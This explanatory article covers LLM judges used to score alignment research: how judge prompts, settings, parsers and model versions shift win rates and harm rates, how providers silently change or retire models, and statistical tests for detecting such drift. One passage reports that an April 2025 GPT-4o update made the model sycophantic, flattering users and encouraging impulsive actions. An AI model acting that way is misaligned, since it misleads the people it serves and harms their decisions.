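# Changes in LLM judges and the comparability of published alignment results

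## What is an LLM judge, and what does its score depend on?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or classifies the outputs of other models. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and keep them from doing harm, use judges to test whether a new training method produces better answers or to measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests. The judge is often a closed model, which runs on a company's servers. Researchers can send it text and get text back through an interface called an API, but they can't inspect the model or keep a copy. If two teams used different versions of the judge or gave it different instructions, their published scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the methods they were testing.

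LLM judges became popular because the other ways of grading open-ended answers are poor. A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but nobody can write an answer key for a travel blog post about Hawaii. People can rate such a post, but this is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. LLM judges are also cheap. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of judging one model on their 500 prompts at about $20. However, a judge with 80% agreement can still differ from the human votes on up to one verdict in five, and two judges may make their errors on different answers.

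Alignment papers give judges three common tasks. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, often from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues expected these scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, because the judge has no second answer to compare with the first. Safety papers mostly use classification, in which the judge decides whether an answer is harmful. If the prompts are adversarial, meaning written to trick the model into misbehaving, papers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of those prompts that led to an answer the judge classified as harmful.

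### From one prompt to a published number

Suppose a team has a new preference-training method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used method of this kind, and SimPO is a later alternative. The team starts with an SFT model, which has already had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and trains it further on the pairs. The team then wants to know whether the model's answers have improved.

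One common test is AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe in detail. It has 805 instructions of the sort that people type into a chatbot. Suppose that one of them asks how to keep a houseplant alive through the winter. The team's model writes an answer. A fixed baseline model, the same for everyone on the leaderboard, has its own answer to the same instruction. Software pastes the instruction and both answers into a prompt for the judge, in random order because judges tend to favour one position, and sends it off. Back comes a probability that the team's answer is the better of the two, say 0.30. The software does this for the other 804 instructions, averages the probabilities and multiplies by 100:

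win rate = 100 × average over prompts of (probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's)

When a judge gives verdicts instead of probabilities, the win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

The houseplant question has little effect on the win rate. If the judge had returned 0.70 instead of 0.30, the win rate would have risen by only 0.05 points. But if the judge favoured the team's style by a further 0.04 on every prompt, the win rate would rise by four points, which is enough for a paper to report an improvement.

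AlpacaEval 2, the current version, also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues introduced it after finding that one model's raw win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on whether they asked it to be concise or verbose. With length control, it varied from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Papers on preference training often report two other benchmarks alongside AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard v0.1, from Li and colleagues, has 500 difficult prompts, many of them technical. The judge writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice per prompt, with the answers swapped the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A statistical model turns these into a win rate. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up,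 and the judge scores the answers without comparing them to a baseline. The table gives the settings that *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists for all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | Judge's task | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Compare two answers | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Compare two answers | Win rate |
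| MT-Bench | 80 | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Rate one answer | Average rating, 1 to 10 |

"GPT-4 Turbo" here means GPT-4-Preview-1106. The other MT-Bench judge is identified only as "GPT-4", with no date, although OpenAI released several versions under that name. The choice of judge can change the score substantially. One DPO-trained model in the SimPO paper scores 7.3 with GPT-4 as the judge and 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo.

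### The parts of a judge configuration

A judge configuration is everything that determines how a model's answers are scored: the judge version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the baseline answers, the parser and the aggregation rule. Changing any of these can change the score for the same answers.

The prompt sets what the judge looks for and what it writes before its verdict. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Researchers also rewrite prompts without renaming the benchmark. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, reports MT-Bench scores from its own judge template. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name "MT-Bench" alone whether the judges in two papers had the same instructions.

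Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how much chance goes into the judge's output. A higher temperature makes less likely words more frequent. An unchanged judge can therefore give the same item different scores on different runs, and test-retest agreement measures how consistent those scores are. Teams use different settings even for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, compared four public code libraries for one multiple-choice science test and found four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. When it tried different settings itself, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions. That test has an answer key, but Epoch AI warns that when a second LLM does the grading, the choice of that LLM can have a sizable effect on the score.

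The baseline answers matter only in pairwise comparison, where a model that wins 30% of the time against a strong model is much better than one that wins 30% of the time against a weak model. The parser is the script that finds the verdict in the judge's text, and it needs a rule for replies that don't fit the expected format. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) reports that relying on parsing scripts alone can shift results by more than 10% on many tasks. That figure is for scripts that read the tested models' answers, but a judge's verdict passes through the same sort of script.

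The score depends, finally, on the aggregation rule, which turns verdicts into one number. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and a tie otherwise. Arena-Hard also runs both orders but feeds all the verdicts into its statistical model. AlpacaEval picks one order at random. These rules give different totals when a judge often changes its verdict after the answers swap places.

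The name a paper gives for its judge may not identify a fixed version, because it can be either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a named version, usually with a date in the name, that the provider says it will not update. An alias is an undated name that the provider can point at a new version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". Google moves its "latest" aliases with every new release and emails users two weeks ahead, but that email doesn't help someone who reads the paper a year later.

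A missing date no longer shows whether a model name is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, as are all the company's undated model IDs from that generation on.

A judge can change in two ways. In a judge replacement, researchers knowingly switch from one version to another, either by choice or because the provider retired the old one. For example, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Deprecation notice*, lists the GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo lines for shutdown in 2026. In a silent change, the judge's behaviour changes but the name the user sees stays the same. The obvious cause is an alias that moves to a new model. A snapshot protects well against silent changes, but not completely. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed but warns that updates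 to the surrounding software, such as safety filters and sampling code, occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The term version drift covers both silent changes and judge replacements over time.

A team can detect drift by comparing how each judge version scores an anchor set, a fixed set of items that often have human labels. Without one, a later team has only the name of the judge version, and often not even that. Laskar and colleagues cite a review which found that only 29.3% of 212 papers gave the version of the model they used. The review covered language models in general, so the share could be higher or lower for judges.

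### A false ranking between two papers

Suppose one paper tests method X using judge A, and another tests method Y using judge B. Both measure how often the trained model breaks a rule, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon. The model trained with X actually breaks the rule in 20% of its answers and the model trained with Y in 15%, so Y is the better method.

Each judge makes two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the judge flags, here the answers that really break the rule. Specificity is the share of true negatives that it clears, here the harmless answers. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Judge B has 0.80 and 0.85. The rate that a judge reports consists of the violations it catches plus the harmless answers it flags by mistake:

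judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For X, scored by judge A: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, or 22%.

For Y, scored by judge B: 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.12 + 0.1275 = 0.2475, or 24.75%.

A reader who compares the two papers will conclude that X is safer by 2.75 points, but Y is actually safer by 5 points. More than half of what judge B flags is harmless. Testing more prompts would only make the two teams more certain of the wrong order, because the error is systematic.

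The direction of the error is also predictable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, and that the judge's two error rates determine the point where overstatement changes to understatement. By the paper's formula, judge A overstates any true rate below 33% and judge B any true rate below 43%. Safety papers often report low violation rates, where most answers are harmless, so a judge's false alarms have a large effect on the reported rate.

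Gaps like the one between A and B are realistic. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives error counts for two candidate judges at Meta, on a labelled set of 1,000 responses of which 83 were violations. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, which gives a measured violation rate of 19.6%. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69, which gives 11.6%. The true rate was 8.3%. The eight-point gap between the two judges is larger than the true difference between X and Y.

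### When one judge scores every method

Most papers do not compare methods across judges. They run the new method and its rivals themselves and score them all with one judge, and this removes much of the problem. Here is what the two judges would report if each had scored both methods:

| | Method X (true rate 20%) | Method Y (true rate 15%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 22% | 17.75% | 4.25 points |
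| Judge B | 28% | 24.75% | 3.25 points |

All these rates are too high, but each judge ranks the methods correctly. Collot and colleagues give the general rule that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. That factor is 0.85 for judge A and 0.65 for judge B. The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, but it keeps its sign as long as the judge does better than guessing. The false ranking came from comparing X scored by judge A with Y scored by judge B. The opposite pairing, with X scored by B and Y by A, would give a gap of 10.25 points, about double the real one.

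The rule depends on the judge being equally accurate on both methods' answers, and there are ordinary reasons why it might not be. Suppose the model trained with Y refuses dangerous requests at length and names the danger, and judge A mistakes some of these refusals for compliance. If judge A's specificity on Y's answers drops from 0.95 to 0.88 as a result, the judged rate for Y becomes 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.85 = 23.7%, above the 22% for X. The judge then ranks X, the worse method, ahead of Y, even though the prompt and settings are the same for both.

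Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known solutions. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5 points behind, with error bars that excluded a tie. Both judges were far better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen than for Gemma. In mathematics, where the two models were practically level, the same judges put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. Agreement between two judges is therefore only weak evidence that their scores are accurate, since both can make the same errors.

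Fiedler compared models from two different developers. Methods that start from the same SFT model presumably produce more similar answers, and a judge's errors on them should be more similar too. But training methods still affect style, most obviously length. Meng and colleagues found that CPO, one of SimPO's rivals, gave answers about 50% longer on average than SimPO's. Judges differ greatly in how they treat length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These models are old and the test is crude, but a method that produced padded answers would have placed higher with the first two judges. In the same paper, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one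 about 25% higher, though Zheng and colleagues thought the data too thin to establish that judges favour their own answers.

Without an answer key, the closest thing to checking a judge is comparing its ranking of models with one made by people. Li and colleagues had four judges rank models on Arena-Hard and compared each ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings have the same order, was 95.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, 77.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% for Llama 3 70B. The prompts and the baseline were the same throughout, so changing the judge was enough to change the ranking. The ranked models ranged in quality from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B, whereas papers on preference training typically compare models much closer in quality, often variants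 of a single model a few points apart.

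## How do closed judge models change, and how can anyone tell?

A team can use the same judge name in two papers and still end up with two different judges, because the provider controls everything behind the API. This can happen in several ways:

- The provider points an alias at a new version.
- Engineers change the software or hardware that runs the model. To save money, they may also switch to a compressed copy with less precise weights, which is called quantization.
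- Someone edits a safety filter or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text.
- A router, which is a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, sends the call to a different company.
- The provider withdraws an option, such as the temperature setting.
- The provider retires the snapshot.

When a provider retires a judge model, a team using it will almost certainly notice, because its script stops working. Withdrawing an option usually produces an error message too, but the other changes don't cause errors.

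Losing an API option can change scores even if the model stays the same. AlpacaEval's software calculates the judge's preference from token probabilities, which some APIs return with the text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned usable token probabilities, while the other closed models in its trial rejected the request or returned nothing usable. A team that switches to a judge without token probabilities has to count verdicts instead, so both the judge and the method of aggregating its judgments change.

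### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence that these models change comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4's results changed a lot:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
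| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak prompt | Answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Coding problems | Code passed the tests as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code without surrounding text | Code passed the tests | 52.0% | 70.0% |
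| Multi-step questions, through an agent | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way, improving from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime numbers. It answered nearly every survey question in both months but changed 27% of its opinions. Chance explains only part of that, because running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changes corrected errors and others introduced them. A judge's average score could likewise stay nearly constant while many individual verdicts changed.

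The table shows the corrected prime-number result. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported those figures. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model could score well on such a test by always answering "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their test, which gave the table's figures of 84.0% and 51.1%.

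The corrected figures suggest that the March version had some ability to tell primes from composites. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84.0% means it also got about 70% of the composites right. The two sets of composites differed in difficulty because Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, many of them even.

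Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection is that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers never repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. The coding result supports their objection. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks, which made the code fail, but once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, it solved more problems than the March version.

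But a change in a judge's behaviour is enough to change its scores. If we treat "prime" as the label to flag, the figures above mean that GPT-4's sensitivity fell from about 98% to 2%, while its specificity rose from about 70% to nearly 100%. A safety judge that changed in the same way would report an attack success rate near zero for almost any set of answers, even if it could still recognise harmful ones.

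A change in the format of a model's answers can also make the parser fail. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets. It followed the instruction on 99.5% of the prompts in March but only 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the word. A parser that accepted only lower case would have discarded nearly every verdict in June. The agent's 1.2% score in March had a similar cause, as the software often couldn't read GPT-4's replies even when they contained the right answer.

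Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so their study shows what can happen when a judge is replaced or an alias moves to another snapshot. It is not evidence that a snapshot itself changed. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT through that year and found that its score on a reading-comprehension test dropped from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The largest shifts came between March and April and between June and July, with little change in April and May, as one would expect if OpenAI replaced the model in steps.

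### Changes under one name

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users found it more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll it back three days later. In a 2025 post about OpenAI's account, the developer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The episode mainly shows how much can change under the name "GPT-4o". A sycophantic model would plausibly be a lenient judge, but this update was to the model in the ChatGPT app, and most papers use judges through the API.

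A case at Anthropic is closer to what a research team might encounter. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ (2025) reported that the causes lay in the infrastructure, routing and code compilation for Claude, which Anthropic runs on three hardware platforms. Willison quotes Anthropic's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

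*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A team using this model as a judge at that time would have recorded the correct model name but still received some faulty verdicts. If every affected verdict had become a coin toss, which is a pessimistic assumption, a win rate of 30% would have become 0.84 × 30% + 0.16 × 50% = 33.2%.

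Edits to system prompts have also caused problems. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which modified instructions reached the version of xAI's Grok on X. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the model less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. The instruction was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the API and the model weights were unaffected. The changes therefore might have affected a judge run inside Claude Code, but not one called directly through the API.

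Changes are more common where a hosting company serves somebody else's open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. On January 29, 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. The company recorded this in its public changelog, but a script that kept asking for the old model would have used the new one as its judge. Chauvin and colleagues found this redirection among eight lasting changes when they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days in their 2026 study. (An endpoint is one model as one company serves it.)

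The broadest survey of this kind is reassuring about judges that come directly from OpenAI. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. One was in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure and one was in xAI's Grok 4, but they found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. Even with no changes in that time, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence. The researchers also set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed small changes. When they asked four of the other providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes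 regularly.

### Retirement dates

Retirement is therefore the better-documented problem for papers that used dated OpenAI snapshots. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page as it stood in August 2026 and from its November update.

| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | September 26, 2025 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | September 26, 2025 | March 26, 2026 |
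| gpt-4-0613 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

OpenAI has published two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, the judge that the SimPO paper used for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Its April 2026 notice gives October 23, 2026. But the August page also lists the model among those already shut down on March 26, and a user who responded to the April notice in *Deprecation notice* reported that it was no longer available through the API. March 26 is therefore the right date for the model itself. The same user thought the October date applied to its fine-tuned versions, which is plausible, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed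 it.

Researchers can no longer rerun those two benchmarks with their original judge through the standard API. The stored answers of the baseline models remain usable, including those of gpt-4-0314 for Arena-Hard, but nobody can generate new ones. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Otherwise it recommends much newer models, such as gpt-5.6-sol in place of gpt-4-0613 on the August page.

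The notice period matters because a team can compare two judges on the same answers only while both are available. OpenAI's stated minimum is six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for models with "preview" in their names. In practice, OpenAI gave six months' notice for gpt-4-1106-preview and three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. A script can check for a judge's shutdown date in the optional "shutdown_date" field that OpenAI's API provides for each model.

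Judge prompts can also disappear. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and its stored, reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, so a team that kept its judge's instructions only there needed to copy them before then.

### Names, fixed prompts and token probabilities

The simplest check is to save the model name that the API returns with each answer. If the provider points an alias to a different model version, the returned name normally changes. However, this check relies on the provider to report the name accurately, and it misses changes that don't affect the name, such as a server fault or an edited system prompt.

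A team can also send the judge a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compare the answers. One answer per prompt is unreliable, as Cacioli (2026) found in *Beyond the Mean* with small open-weight models. He gave 2,000 exam questions to Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably declined on 10.3%. A team comparing one answer per question at temperature 0 would have missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise. Three answers per question were enough for good reliability in his data. His questions had answer keys, but the same approach should work for a judge's verdicts.

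Running a large benchmark repeatedly is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own 2025 method is far cheaper. It sends the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when the model is unchanged, partly because a server processes several users' requests together, so the method averages repeated requests and tests whether the averages have changed more than chance would explain. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

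The method is limited because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large router, returned token probabilities. Providers can also block requests for such short outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, a model should always return the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences make it alternate between them. Even a slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of the two. The researchers found such prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method depends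 on control over the temperature, so it would work less well if a provider removed that setting.

Some methods try to identify the model instead of detecting a change. Models are bad at making random choices, such as picking a random number, and each model has its own biases. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses these biases to help identify which model is answering.

### A two-sample test, step by step

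*Model Equality Testing* takes a more general approach, and it works with ordinary text output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. A team that wanted to check its judge would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 extracts from Wikipedia, each of which the model had to continue.
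2. Collect about ten answers per prompt while the judge is in its original state, and save them. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a limit of 50 tokens.
3. Later, collect the same number of answers with the same settings.
4. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. This count measures how similar two answers are.
5. Compute the distance between the old and new sets:

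distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

6. Mix the old and new answers together, divide them at random into two sets of the original size and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the judge has changed.

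Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new answers. If the judge is unchanged, an old and a new answer should also match at about 20 positions, so the distance should be about 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 15, the distance is 10. The random divisions then show whether 10 is more than chance would produce.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real change. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, a technique that leaves a statistical mark in a model's text. It was above 50% against even a short round of fine-tuning. The test nearly always detected a swap to a completely different model, although its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models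 in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Researchers who choose an open-weight judge for its stability may therefore not get the published model if they call it through a hosting company.

The test is much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It can also miss small changes. In the 2025 comparison by Chauvin and colleagues, which included very slight modifications, it scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while their token-probability method scored 0.92. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. At a 5% threshold, a team that tests an unchanged judge every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

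A bigger limitation is that readers can check a closed judge for changes only against answers that somebody saved when it was originally used. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the original and generate a reference set. The rank-based test that *DiFR* (2025) describes requires a local copy of the reference model. If the original team didn't save any answers from a closed judge, a later reader can't test whether the judge behind the published scores was the same as the one available now.

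Finally, a detected change need not affect the scores. Gao and colleagues compared their distances with differences in accuracy on a coding test and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). A judge might phrase its explanations differently and still reach the same verdicts. A team can test for changes in scoring more directly by using its real judge prompts and comparing only the verdicts. This ignores changes in wording, though it may also miss subtler changes in the judge. It can show that verdicts have shifted, but the team needs human-labelled anchors to tell whether they have become more accurate.

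## What happens to scores when one judge version replaces another?

To measure how far scores move when a judge changes, a team has to give both versions the same items with the same prompt. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with 348 research proposals and three pairs of open-weight judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Because the weights were open, they could fix the exact version of each judge, and no provider could change one partway through the study.

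The proposals come from papers submitted to machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, and human reviewers had already rated how sound each one was. Zhang and Yang reserved 48 as an anchor set: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 form the pool, which represents the material a team would score in practice. Most pool results use only 220 of these. Before each stage, the researchers fixed their prompts, settings and analysis in writing, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards.

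### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a short formula:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here x is a proposal, and z(x) lists the judge's assessments of it on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The sum w · z(x) weights each criterion by how much it counts. The constant b sets how lenient or harsh the judge is overall. The function g converts the total into the final score, and a higher total always gives a higher score. A new version of the judge can differ from the old one in b, w or g, and each change affects scores differently.

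If only b changes, every total moves by the same amount. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin, as when someone moves the zero point of a scale. Average scores rise or fall and borderline proposals may cross a pass mark, but the ranking stays the same, and a team can convert old scores into new ones. The conversion still works if all the weights grow by the same factor c. Undo the old g to recover the total, subtract the old b, multiply by c, add the new b and apply the new g:

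new score = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new)

Every step preserves the order, so the whole conversion does too.

If the weights change relative to each other, no such conversion exists. Take three invented proposals and a judge that first weights soundness and novelty equally, then gives soundness three quarters of the weight:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
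|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 |

The old judge scored C above A, but the new judge reverses that order. A and B both scored 6 under the old judge and are now two points apart. A formula based only on the old score must give A and B the same new score, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. The only way to get the new scores is to run the new judge on the items.

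The last possibility is that g becomes almost flat over the range where most proposals fall. Totals that used to give scores from 4 to 8 might now all give 7 after rounding. Converting old scores to the new scale would then be pointless, because the new scores barely distinguish one proposal from another.

### What happened to the three pairs

The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the judges' scores, with 95% intervals in brackets. The fourth column gives the difference between the average scores of the sound and the flawed anchors, also in SD, first for the old version and then the new. The last column gives the share of the old version's top 30% that dropped out under the new version.

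| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Sound minus flawed | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 1.88, then 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 1.00, then 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient (0.34 to 0.96) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) | 0.73, then 0.24 | 59% |

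Qwen comes closest to shifting every score by the same amount. The new version scored about half a point higher than the old one, and the size of the shift is similar in the anchors and the pool.

For Gemma, the pool interval includes zero, but the average combines shifts in opposite directions that largely cancel out. When Zhang and Yang divided the pool into thirds by the human reviewers' ratings, the new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. One would hope to see these shifts from a better judge, and the new Gemma followed the reviewers' soundness ratings most closely of the six judges. A replacement can therefore improve a judge and still make its scores incomparable with the old ones.

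Mistral-Small 3.2 distinguished between proposals less well than its predecessor. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its higher average is weak evidence that it was more lenient. Every reply was readable, which rules out a parser fault, and the judge wrote a different justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. The judge failed at turning its assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt cut the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. On 48 pieces of code, the same version spread its scores normally, although it was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor. Checking the new judge only on code would therefore not have revealed the failure on proposals.

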